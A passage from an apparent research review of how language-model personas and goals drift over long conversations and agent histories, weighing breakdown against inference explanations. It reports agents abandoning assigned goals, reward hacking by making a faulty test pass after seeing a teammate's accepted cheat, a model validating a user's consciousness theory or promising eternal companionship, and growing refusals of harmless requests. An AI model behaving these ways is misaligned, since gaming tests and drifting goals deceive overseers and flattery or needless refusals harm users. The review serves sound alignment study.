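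When accuracy falls after an error-free history, Sinha and colleagues attribute the fall to length. If accuracy at the same turn is even lower after a history containing errors, they attribute the additional loss to those errors.

In Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level even after an error-free history, and it fell further as the researchers raised the share of errors in that history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they still got worse as the share of errors rose.

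The drop in accuracy after an error-free history supports the view that drift is a failure on unfamiliar input, since nothing in a hundred correct answers suggests a careless character. The drop also looks like a limitation that larger models mostly overcome, at least over 100 short turns.

The accuracy lost to errors in the context supports the inference reading. If wrong totals lowered accuracy only because they were unfamiliar, larger models should have coped better with them, as they did with length, but they did not. Sinha and colleagues compare the effect to in-context learning. In both cases the model produces the most likely continuation of its context, and larger models do this better. A defender of the breakdown reading can reply that a model may generalise well to one kind of unfamiliar text and badly to another, such as a long run of uncorrected mistakes.

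The models can't have copied the wrong totals, because each turn called for a new number. They could have carried over the more general pattern that totals in this transcript often don't follow from the dictionary. A model might infer from this that the speaker is careless. Or it might become less certain of the rule connecting words to totals, because the examples often break it. The second explanation is still inference from context, but it doesn't require inferring anything about a speaker.

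With thinking turned on, Qwen3's accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Training with rewards may have directed the models more toward succeeding at the task and less toward continuing the text. Alternatively, the models may reason about each new turn independently because the software removes their reasoning from earlier turns. In the reasoning that the researchers read, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

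If the reward explanation is right, developers can train this kind of inference away, but if the removal explanation is right, a thinking model might become vulnerable again once its old reasoning stays in the context. When the researchers asked Gemma3 models to reason step by step and kept the reasoning in the history, errors in the history still did harm. This result doesn't decide between the two explanations, because the Gemma3 models differed from the thinking models both in having their earlier reasoning visible and in their training. The researchers had to keep the reasoning because, without it, the models followed the format of their earlier answers and stopped reasoning after a few turns, even though they were instructed to reason.

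In another test, Sinha and colleagues let Gemma3 12B see only its most recent turns, and it sustained the task for longer. By contrast, Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that success fell faster with the number of steps when models had a shortened history, on tasks such as tracking account balances and applying a series of edits to a string. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. Sinha and colleagues used a running total, where the latest answer contains everything the model needs from the past. Mittal suggests that in the other tasks, a shortened history removed earlier reasoning that the models relied on.

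Mittal also put all the steps into a single message, so that the model had no earlier answers to read. Success fell about as fast with the number of steps as it did in a normal conversation, and Mittal concluded that the number of steps causes the decline. But success on the whole task falls as steps are added even if the error rate per step is constant, so this result can't show whether the models drifted. The nine models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were also old or small.

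Some evidence suggests that a model's past errors also affect its later answers outside arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues read labelled failures on three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, though they warn that such judgements are subjective. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that errors in earlier turns can lead a model into mistakes even on problems where it was initially confident. A model's accuracy without such errors was a poor predictor of its accuracy with them.

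### Replacing an agent's history

An agent can pursue the wrong goal without making any arithmetic mistakes. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested what causes this in the simulated stock trading described earlier. In the version that produced the most drift, the agent's lasting goal was to minimise emissions, but its instructions told it to pursue profit until the fund reached a target size and then return to minimising emissions. Drift increased with the length of the profit phase. A longer phase added more text after the instructions and gave the agent more examples of itself seeking profit.

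To test distance alone, the researchers replaced the whole profit phase with an equally long user message that repeated a single token. News and emails favouring profit still arrived afterwards. Drift was much lower than with the real history and rose only slightly with length, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell stocks that no longer suited its goal.

The inference reading predicts this result for filler. Such filler is also very strange text, so the result counts against the idea that any sufficiently odd context will make an agent drift from its goal. A defender of the breakdown reading can point out that a single block of repetition may be easy for a model to ignore, whereas thousands of tokens of prices, emails and tool results are not.

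A second test kept the user's messages but replaced all the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with a sentence of random strings. An agent that copied this pattern would never call its trading tools and would get the maximum drift score. Drift rose with the number of such turns, and the models that drifted most in the original setting tended to be the most affected. Arike and colleagues took these results as support for pattern matching, in which an agent repeats the behaviour it sees in its context. But most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

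Even if the effect is real, it is poor evidence that the agents inferred a character. Random strings don't imply an investor who prefers profit, and an agent that stops using its tools hasn't adopted another goal. The strings were also unfamiliar input, which could explain the effect. But unfamiliarity may not be the full explanation, because both tests used strange filler, and the filler did much more harm in the agent's own turns than in a user message. The models were apparently responding to what the agent in the transcript had been doing.

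The third test swapped the histories of the best and worst models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a profit phase written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude had never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs with its own history, but it bought some when it continued GPT-4o mini's. Most of the individual differences were again not significant, and Claude remained far better than GPT-4o mini with either history.

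Pattern matching can also keep an agent pursuing its original goal. When the models faced pressure but no temporary goal, and the system prompt stated their goal emphatically, they drifted very little. Arike and colleagues suggest that these agents may have kept to the goal by repeating their earlier responses. If so, whether a long history protects or weakens a goal depends on whether the earlier responses followed it, which is hard to explain by length.

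The agents' descriptions of their goals suggest that more than their trades had changed. At the end of runs that combined pressure with a temporary goal, GPT-4o mini usually named a goal close to the competing one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. An agent that only repeated its past trades could still have named its assigned goal. But these agents had just read many messages about profit and may have based their answers on those.

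### Inheriting another model's history

The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested hardly drifted in 30 steps of trading under pressure. In other runs, GPT-4o mini traded for the first 30 steps and strayed from its assigned goal of maximising profit, and the newer models then took over for 10 more. Both trading histories were 30 steps long, but their content differed.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the right goal.

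Menon and colleagues also used histories with a temporary goal. GPT-4o mini pursued lower emissions for 16 or 32 steps, then traded for 10 more steps in which it should have returned to pursuing profit. A newer model then took over. In the last test, each model read 15 steps of its own trading for profit, and the researchers then changed the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. The table shows which models consistently ended up following the goal in their system prompt.

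| Model | After GPT-4o mini's drifted run | After a 16-step temporary goal | After a 32-step temporary goal | After its own run with the opposite goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | No | No | No | Yes |
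| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | No | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | No |

The inference reading explains the main result well. The newer models handled 30 steps of trading under pressure but failed when the same number of steps showed an agent ignoring its goal. A more explicit system prompt made GPT-5 mini consistently faithful where it had struggled before, as we would expect if models rely more on the history when their instructions are vague. However, the more explicit prompt had little effect on most models.

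GPT-4o mini's writing may be unfamiliar to the newer models, which could explain their drift as a failure on unfamiliar input. The last test removes that difference by having each model read its own text, and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B still followed the old goal. But a system prompt that no longer matches the first 15 steps is also unusual. These two models may not have noticed the change, or they may have treated their own consistent behaviour as better evidence of what the user wanted.

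After the 32-step temporary goal, most models spent new money on profitable stocks as instructed, but failed to sell the environmental stocks they had inherited with the transcript. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt told the agents to use the whole budget. But an agent that buys the right stocks has not clearly adopted another investor's goal, and may just have neglected to sell the old ones.

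The effect was weaker in a second simulation, where the agent had to rank emergency patients by whether they had insurance while messages urged it to rank them by medical need. Only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after taking over a drifted history. Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that the task is simpler, since sorting a queue leaves less doubt about what to do. The models may also have preferred one goal to the other. The effect of a drifted history therefore depends on the task.

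### Neutral text that does harm

In the experiments described so far, the content of the history mattered more than its length. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports an exception, where irrelevant text severely hurt performance. Qwen3-8B, a small model run with thinking turned off, processed 400 ledger records one at a time. For each record, it increased a written counter by one, added two numbers, copied a code, and reported whether the code had appeared before.

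Without added text, the counter was right in all 8,000 steps over 20 runs, and a repeat on a second machine gave the same result. The study then placed a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before each record. With this added text, the counter failed in every run on both machines, while the model's addition and copying showed no clear decline.

If drift were correct inference from context, irrelevant prose should have had little effect, since it contains no evidence for a character who miscounts. Length can't explain the failure either. At step 100 the block made the prompt only about 14% longer, and without the block the counter lasted through 300 further steps of growing context. The software removed each block after the model answered, so the model always read a history of plain records followed by one cluttered message. The study suggests that this may disturb the layout the model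 relies on to continue the count. That would be a failure on unfamiliar input, but the unfamiliar part is confined to the last message and would be just as odd in a short conversation.

Even relevant text could cause errors. Repeating the task's rules before each record caused a mistake about duplicates within 25 steps in all eight runs and broke the counter in six. If the model had been inferring what kind of task it was doing, the correct rules should have helped.

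A follow-up changed the history instead, adding 10 to the counter in one of the model's own answers at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. A reminder of the true count before each message corrected the counter within two steps. The task had asked the model to add one to the previous value, which required no view about who was counting, so copying the false count forward need not mean that the model believed its own history.

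The reminder also counteracted the irrelevant block. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs with the block alone, in 19 with the block and a neutral sentence of the reminder's length, and in none with the block and the reminder. The content of the added words therefore mattered more than their number. These results come from one small model and a very simple counter, and the reminders came from a program that always had the right answer.

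Neutral text can also change whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added large amounts of padding to agent tasks and measured refusals and performance. Refusals became more common in one model, became less common in another, and stayed frequent in a third. Some models also became much worse at harmless tasks.

The breakdown reading explains these results better. Meaningless padding contains no evidence for either a more cautious character or a more compliant one, and changes in opposite directions look like a loss of control. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that training may concentrate on short inputs, which would make long tasks off-distribution. They also suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the new refusals.

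A defender of the inference reading can answer that much of the padding was random tokens, so the input was strange as well as long, as it was with Du and colleagues' blank space. They can also answer that a refusal may not be a moral judgement if the model can no longer do the task. Both answers are reasonable, but they imply that some changes in safety-related behaviour have nothing to do with personas.

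### Copying, or inferring the situation

Where content does change behaviour, the simplest explanation is that models copy. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) argues that agents get worse over many turns because they imitate their own earlier responses. As the context grew, the models' attention to those responses increased steadily, while their attention to user inputs stayed fairly stable. Copying would produce this pattern, but attention to a passage doesn't prove that the passage caused the next action.

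*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real conversation. A user asked for code to plot data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. With its earlier reply in the context, the model carried over a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code, and nothing in the example suggests a change in the model's character.

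Huang and colleagues also replayed many real conversations with each earlier reply cut to a one-sentence summary. A second model often judged the new answers as good as or better than those written with the full history. Cutting the replies removed both length and old mistakes, so the average result doesn't show which removal helped.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, found a case where copying predicts the wrong result. They paused agents that had entered a wrong value partway through a task such as filling in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from 319 of these points with several versions of the history, but the plan always contained the wrong value. The score was the share of the next few unfinished or wrong entries that the model got right by the end.

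| History that the model read | Entries right at the end |
|---|---|
| Original, with the error | 50.1% |
| Original, plus a neutral note | 50.6% |
| Original, plus a note giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten so that the agent appears to have entered the correct value | 43.7% |

If the model were copying values from its history, it should have done better with the rewritten history than with the original, because the correct value had replaced the wrong one. Instead, it did about six points worse. If the model were inferring from the history whether the agent was careful or careless, it should also have improved, since the rewritten history shows a more competent agent. An error-free history did help in Sinha and colleagues' task, but the history was the only context there. Here, the plan still contained an error, and the history implied that nobody needed to fix it.

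The natural explanation is that the models used the history to infer the state of the task. This explanation is incomplete because nearly two-thirds of the loss fell on entries that the rewriting didn't mention, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no mechanism for that. The note and the rewritten action also differed in who appeared to be speaking, not only in whether they were true. The neutral note, which was as long as the helpful note, had no clear effect on these tasks. But on another benchmark, a neutral note raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by about seven points, so adding neutral text can affect performance.

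On that second benchmark, Pakhomov and colleagues kept the history's wording fixed and varied whether a change to a database was actually present. The history reported that the change had either succeeded or failed. When the change was missing, a report of success lowered the models' success rate from 45% to 28%. When it was present, the same report raised the rate from 38% to 49%. The models acted on the reported outcome, which is hard to describe as either copying or a loss of function.

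### Learning what is allowed

An agent can also infer from its context what others permit. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems in which every correct solution failed one faulty test. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer the test expected. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

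Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a file that showed their teammates' earlier code. When the file contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Other models responded less strongly. In a later experiment, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. A single example in a short context had a large effect, so the change in behavior did not require a long context or a slow accumulation of errors.

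Vaid considers whether the accepted cheat acts as permission or supplies a method, since an agent whose honest code keeps failing now has a working example. Both explanations are partly right. When Vaid left the cheat in place and added a line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance, the cheating rate fell from 96% to 68%. The method was still visible, so the fall must come from what the line implied about the cheat. But many agents still used a method they knew others had rejected. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated.

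Copying does not fully explain some results. In one experiment, agents saw no cheats, only six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test. Of these agents, 14% cheated, compared with none when the file was empty. They may have inferred that an honest solution could not pass. In another experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem and an empty file in the same conversation. Of these, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had also been empty.

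We would expect that carry-over if the first problem had changed the agent's view of the rules or of what kind of agent it was, but the agent may also have remembered a general trick. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% without exposure, so most of the effect depended on having the original conversation in the context. In networks of 256 agents, where submissions had no labels, none of the 3,055 agents that attempted a second problem cheated.

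If agents were mainly inferring their own character, their own past cheating should be the strongest evidence. Vaid showed agents the same accepted cheat, presented either as a teammate's work or as their own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the cheat when it was presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied it when it was presented as their own. This difference fits better with agents inferring what the group allows than with agents inferring their own character. But both rates are so close to the maximum that the comparison is a weak measure of how much each kind of evidence counts.

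The effect of changing one label is hard to explain as a failure on unfamiliar input, since both versions of the file were about equally familiar. One could reply that post-training contains few examples of teams with shared files, so the model's usual rule-following didn't extend to them. That could explain why the model broke the rule at all, but not why this depended on the label.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test, so it had evidently found the problem rather than merely failed to write the cheat. It had the same evidence as the other models about what its teammates had done and what the system had accepted. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain the difference in behavior.

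## How personas change in ordinary conversations and coding sessions

In the previous section's experiments, researchers chose what went into the history and often planted mistakes or misconduct there. Most users instead ask for help with an essay or a program, talk about a bad week, or ask a chatbot whether it is conscious, but the chatbot's character still sometimes changes. Testing the two readings on these conversations requires measuring how far the model is from the Assistant persona at each turn.

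### A measure of distance from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues built a measure from the internal activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and asked every character the same 240 questions. They worded each character's instruction five ways, which produced 1,200 replies per character. A second model graded how fully each reply played the part, and the researchers dropped replies that didn't play it. They then averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get a vector, or list of numbers, for each character. To get the Assistant's vector, they asked the same questions with no instruction or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

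The Assistant Axis is the difference between the Assistant's vector and the average character's:

axis = *v*(Assistant) − average of *v*(character).

A reply's position is the projection of its activations onto this axis, or how far they extend along it. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (5, 2) for the Assistant and (1, 2) for the characters. The axis would run along the first number, so a reply at (3, 9) would be positioned halfway between the two averages, and its second number wouldn't matter.

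Two checks suggest that the axis measures what it is named for. First, the researchers looked for the direction in which the characters differed most from one another. It was much the same in all three models, with consultants and reviewers towards one end and bards and ghosts towards the other. The Assistant's vector lay almost at the consultants' end. Second, they steered the models along the axis. Models pushed away from the Assistant were more willing to take on another identity. For example, when told to act as an economist, Qwen normally explained that it was a language model, but under this steering it claimed to come from São Paulo.

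The position shows how far a model is from the Assistant but not which character the model has adopted. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Across 2,750 opening exchanges with different characters, the position of the first reply correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often the model then answered harmful questions. Harmful answers were very rare near the Assistant end.

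### Four kinds of conversation

To study how personas change in ordinary conversations, Lu and colleagues had three other models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, play the user. The researchers generated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics: coding, writing, the user's emotional troubles, and the nature of AI.

In the coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In the therapy-like and philosophical ones, they finished much further towards the other end of the axis. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users. Since every kind of conversation had the same limit on turns, length alone can't explain the difference.

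The new character also suited the conversation. In one of the paper's case studies, a user believed they were discovering a theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen ended up calling the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, a user confided a traumatic experience and withdrew from other people, and Qwen promised "I will be with you forever". The inference reading explains why Qwen became a fellow believer in the first conversation and a devoted companion in the second.

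The steering results partly support the breakdown reading. When the researchers steered Llama and Gemma very far from the Assistant persona, both models began to write mystical, poetic prose, even when told to play something as mundane as a debugger. A model that loses the Assistant persona for any reason might therefore turn mystical, so a mystical turn in a conversation about consciousness is weak evidence that the model inferred a mystical persona from the conversation. The devoted companion persona is harder to explain this way.

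### What the latest message predicts

Lu and colleagues then asked which messages move a model. They converted about 15,000 user messages per model into vectors that represent their meaning, and used these to predict the position of the model's next reply. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

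Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept the models close to the Assistant persona. They moved away from it when users pressed them to reflect on how they work, demanded that they describe their experience, asked for writing in a particular voice, or shared something painful.

If length alone caused drift, the meaning of a message would predict little beyond how late in the conversation it came. The figures also count against slow accumulation of evidence. Let *x*ₜ be the model's position after message *t*, and *e*ₜ the effect of that message. The two simplest possibilities are

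accumulation: *x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

latest message only: *x*ₜ = *e*ₜ.

Lu and colleagues found that a message predicts the position better than it predicts the change in position. If effects accumulated, the reverse should be true, because the change would be that message's effect, while the position would also include the effects of all the earlier messages.

If only the latest message mattered, a figure near 10% would be unsurprising. Suppose the latest message explains 60% of the variation in position and the rest is noise. If the effects of successive messages were uncorrelated, the latest message would explain 30% of the variation in the change, because the previous turn contributes half of that variation. But people tend to stay on a subject, and if the effects of neighbouring messages have a correlation of 0.5, the figure falls to about 11%.

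Earlier messages may still matter despite this result, because the latest message also carries information about the conversation it came from. "I took a pottery class last month and my hands shook" almost certainly comes from a therapy-like conversation, and the kind of conversation by itself predicts much of the position. The regression can't separate the effect of the latest message from that of the whole conversation before it.

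Lu and colleagues point out that users' messages also depend on the conversation. A warm reply encourages a more personal message, which leads to a warmer reply. The conversation can then move slowly away from the Assistant persona even if the model responds only to the latest message, because earlier replies have influenced that message.

These results fit the inference reading badly if the model has one fixed character to identify and every line adds evidence about it. They fit better if the character can change from turn to turn, because the model would then give most weight to the latest lines. A form of the breakdown reading also remains possible, since post-training may hardly cover demands to describe an inner life, even in short conversations.

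These findings come from simulated users and from open models that were not trained to reason. Lu and colleagues think the simulated conversations may not fully represent real ones.

### Real coding sessions

A cleaner test of the history's effect is to hold the last message fixed and change everything before it. Ding and colleagues did this with 57 real sessions that 29 people donated, most of them software work. The agent was Claude Code in 32 sessions and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, in the other 25. The sessions ran from 28 to 2,484 user turns.

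The unrelated questions at the end of each copied context covered the model's identity, experiences, preferences, relationship with the user, and life as a coder. The main results use five questions about life as a coder, such as "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the Assistant). The tested model also answered the same questions after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is the average grade after filler minus the average grade after the real session, so a positive gap means the session's content lowered the grades more than the filler did.

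Twenty-three models from ten organisations read the same 9,643-step session, cut at 12 points. Seventeen had a gap of at least 0.30. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Grade after filler | Grade after the real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
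| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

A gap near zero can mean that a model answered like the Assistant after both kinds of text, as with Llama, or after neither, as with Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 therefore had little room to drift further.

The change was narrow. On simple facts, such as seven times eight, the gap was zero for 21 of the 22 models. The gap was also small on questions such as "Are you a person?" The models still presented themselves as AI but talked more freely about their tastes and experiences.

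The gap also appeared early. With denser measurements, it reached 0.68 after one step in Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.64 by the fifth step in Haiku 4.5, and 0.68 by the twenty-fifth in Sonnet 4.6. Across all 57 sessions, the gap declined slightly from the early to the late measurements. Most of these measurements used a window of about 30,000 characters, so the context did not grow during a session. However, a repeat with complete histories also found almost no change from start to end. Neither compounding errors nor growing length would produce this pattern.

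Compaction made little difference either. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by −0.03 on average, within the range Ding and colleagues had decided in advance to count as no change. But in the session that all 23 models read, the next measurement came 100 steps after each compaction. Drift can appear within 25 steps, so compaction might have restored the Assistant briefly before new coding text displaced it again. The result may also not apply to newer agents, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) announced a new way for Codex to preserve and retrieve context when the window fills.

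### What in a coding session causes the shift

A shuffled session, or someone else's, shifted the replies about as much as the original did, so the models were not inferring a character from the details of one project. They could still have been picking up a manner of speaking. A coding agent's replies in these sessions are direct and often in the first person, and any stretch of them shows a speaker who commits to opinions about code. Sessions from Claude Code also caused about twice as much drift in the same model as sessions from Codex. A difference in the two agents' manner would explain this, but Ding and colleagues treat it only as a correlation because the sessions differed in other ways.

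A test of formatting also suggests that the model picked up the session's style more than it lost ability. Ding and colleagues asked for a single command with no introduction and no formatting. Late in the session, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer was about 14 times as long as its answer after filler text. When the instruction fixed the exact output, such as one word or a short piece of structured data, the session made no difference. A model that could no longer follow instructions should have failed there too.

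One comparison favours the view that drift is a failure on unfamiliar input. In a set of control runs, replies after real sessions scored 0.20 below replies after filler and 0.68 below replies with no history. If the two comparisons are otherwise alike, meaningless filler caused more than two-thirds of the change from a fresh chat. Filler contains no speaker with opinions about Python, so it may simply weaken a habit of disclaiming preferences that the model learned in short, clean chats. However, the model's own earlier turns were also filler, so the history gave no evidence of a careful Assistant.

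The size of the effect also depends on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the model under test, the main judge found an average gap of about 0.17 across all 57 sessions. Across five judges, the average ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, and their consensus was only 0.04. The judges did agree on which models drifted more, and counts of phrases such as "I don't have" and "my favorite" separated the drifted replies without any judge.

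Newer models differ from one another at least as much as older ones do. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest in the study, while Claude Fable 5.1 had a gap of 0.16 and GPT-6 Astra had a gap of 0.01. Developers train all such models heavily on agent tasks, so unfamiliarity with long coding sessions probably doesn't explain Opus 5's result.

### Reconciling the two results on coding

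Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps a model close to the Assistant, but Ding and colleagues found that it moves most models away. Session length can't be the main reason the results differ. Ding and colleagues' sessions were hundreds of times longer, and they present their work as extending the earlier study to longer sessions, but they measured drift within the first 25 steps.

A better explanation is that the two groups measured different replies. Lu and colleagues measured the model while it answered a question about code, and such questions keep it near the Assistant. Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask about tastes and feelings, and these questions are similar to the ones that move it away. A history of coding could change how the model talks about itself without changing its technical answers. On this account, the latest message has the most influence, but the history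 still matters when that message allows more than one kind of reply.

The measures differ too. Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B back towards the Assistant along Lu and colleagues' axis after a coding session. The model's position on the axis recovered, but the judge's grades fell slightly. They tried only one layer of one model, but the result suggests that a model can name a favourite language without moving far along the axis.

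Two of the models appear in both studies. Llama 3.3 70B stayed close to the Assistant while coding in the first study and had no drift gap in the second, so its results agree. Qwen 3 32B also stayed within the Assistant's range while coding in the first study, but Ding and colleagues found a positive gap in all 57 sessions, averaging 0.47. The difference for Qwen must come from the questions, the measures or the sessions.

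Drift may also depend on which model wrote the earlier text. In the comparison of 23 models, all of them read a session that Claude had written, so most were continuing another model's words. Ding and colleagues did not test whether each model drifts the same way after a session it wrote itself. In Lu and colleagues' study, the models always wrote their own replies.

### When an assigned character fades

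Models can also drift towards the Assistant persona. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash and six open models, with between 4 and 49 billion parameters, play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. A system prompt described the character once, at the start, and each dialogue then ran for more than 100 rounds. In half of the dialogues, the user interviewed the character with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" In the other half, the user made requests taken from real chats, such as one for a shortbread recipe.

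The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and asked test questions at each one. The characters faded in both kinds of dialogue, and faster when the user asked for help with tasks. The models' personality scores moved towards those of the same models with no character, and the number of word patterns that distinguished the two fell by 41%, so the models were not becoming erratic. Fading also made them safer. For example, Gemma 3 27B playing Lestat explained how to hurt someone at the start, but refused after 102 rounds of interview.

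Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest the lost-instruction form of the breakdown reading, in which the growing dialogue dilutes the description of the character. The interviews support this, because Lestat's character faded even though the evidence for it should have grown stronger, since every question prompted the model to speak as Lestat and its early replies did. On questions about a character's own background, the decline was also about the same in both kinds of dialogue. None of the dialogues exceeded the model's context window, so the description was always available to the model. Larger models lost less of the character, as we would expect if retaining a distant instruction depends partly on ability.

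Personas faded faster in task dialogues even when the researchers controlled for the number of tokens, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that people often ask assistants for shortbread recipes but seldom ask vampires, so each request is some evidence that an assistant is speaking. Because these requests come from outside the model, they can shift a coherent predictor's average forecast, whereas its own words cannot. A simpler possibility is that a useful recipe leaves less room for Lestat than an answer about his childhood does, so the task may limit how much of the character appears without changing what the model infers.

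One of Lu and colleagues' case studies points towards inference. When a user told Qwen to be a broker of inside information, its position moved far from the Assistant. It moved back towards the Assistant when the user asked for explanations and practical advice, and away again when the user asked about the broker's background. If the instruction's effect had only faded as the conversation went on, it would not have strengthened again at that question. Qwen had gone along with the earlier unethical requests, but after enough explanations it refused a request about a fake passport in half of the runs.

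Some changes in the long dialogues were not a return to the default. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that, in the interviews, models playing a character became more likely to refuse harmless requests, even though they already refused more of them at the start than the same models without a character. Gemma, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first gave advice on staging a massacre for a television show, but after 102 rounds it refused to do so "even for a fictional TV show". If the models had lost the persona instruction or inferred that they should act as the ordinary Assistant, we would expect them to refuse fewer harmless requests over time.

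### What developers report about current models

Developers publish safety tests of new models in system cards, and several cards from 2025 and 2026 cover conversations of more than one turn. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn tests. Mythos 5.1 was weaker in the shortest exchanges, where it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In the June card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported overall results comparable to those of Sonnet 4.6, though Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns earlier in the conversation about where a request was leading.

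OpenAI has focused on subjects close to those that caused the most drift in Lu and colleagues' models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August version of GPT-5 with an October update. The score (higher is better) rose from 0.507 to 0.976 on a test of replies to users who show signs of emotional reliance on the chatbot, and from 0.273 to 0.926 on mental health. OpenAI notes that the error rates do not represent average use. Such large gains within two months suggest that much of the weakness came from gaps in post-training rather than a fixed limit of the model. This is consistent with both explanations of drift, since more training could make such conversations familiar or make the Assistant a more probable speaker in them.

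OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in serious cases where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes multi-turn attempts to bypass the model's safeguards and mental-health tests with simulated users. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) includes long-context benchmarks, but these measure how well a model uses a long input, not whether its character stays consistent.

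A single score for a multi-turn test doesn't show whether the model's behavior changed during the test, so these reports are only indirect evidence about drift. One document, Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), does name a change over time. It lists "caution that builds up" among the patterns specific to that model and Claude Mythos 5.2. If the caution builds up over a session, it is drift in the opposite direction from the companion who promised to stay forever, and closer to Gemma's growing reluctance to help with a television script.

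## Which fixes each reading supports

If a model drifts because long conversations are unlike its training, the obvious remedy is to train it on long conversations. Some of them should contain the model's own earlier output, including mistakes, just as DAgger trains a learner on the situations its own actions lead to. A company that can't retrain the model can keep the context short or repeat instructions the model has stopped following.

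If the model is inferring a character from its context, the log-odds formula suggests other remedies. Developers can raise the Assistant's starting probability, add text that is evidence for the Assistant, or train the model to give less weight to its own past behaviour as evidence of which character it is.

A stronger prior mostly delays drift. In the earlier example, the log odds of a rival persona were −6 + 1.5√*N*, and the persona took over at 16 examples. To delay that until 400 examples, the log odds would have to start at −30, a probability of about one in ten trillion. Halving the weight of each example quadruples the number needed without changing the starting odds. If the model gave its own past behaviour no weight, no amount of it would make the persona take over.

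| Remedy | Why it should help if drift is breakdown | Why it should help if drift is inference |
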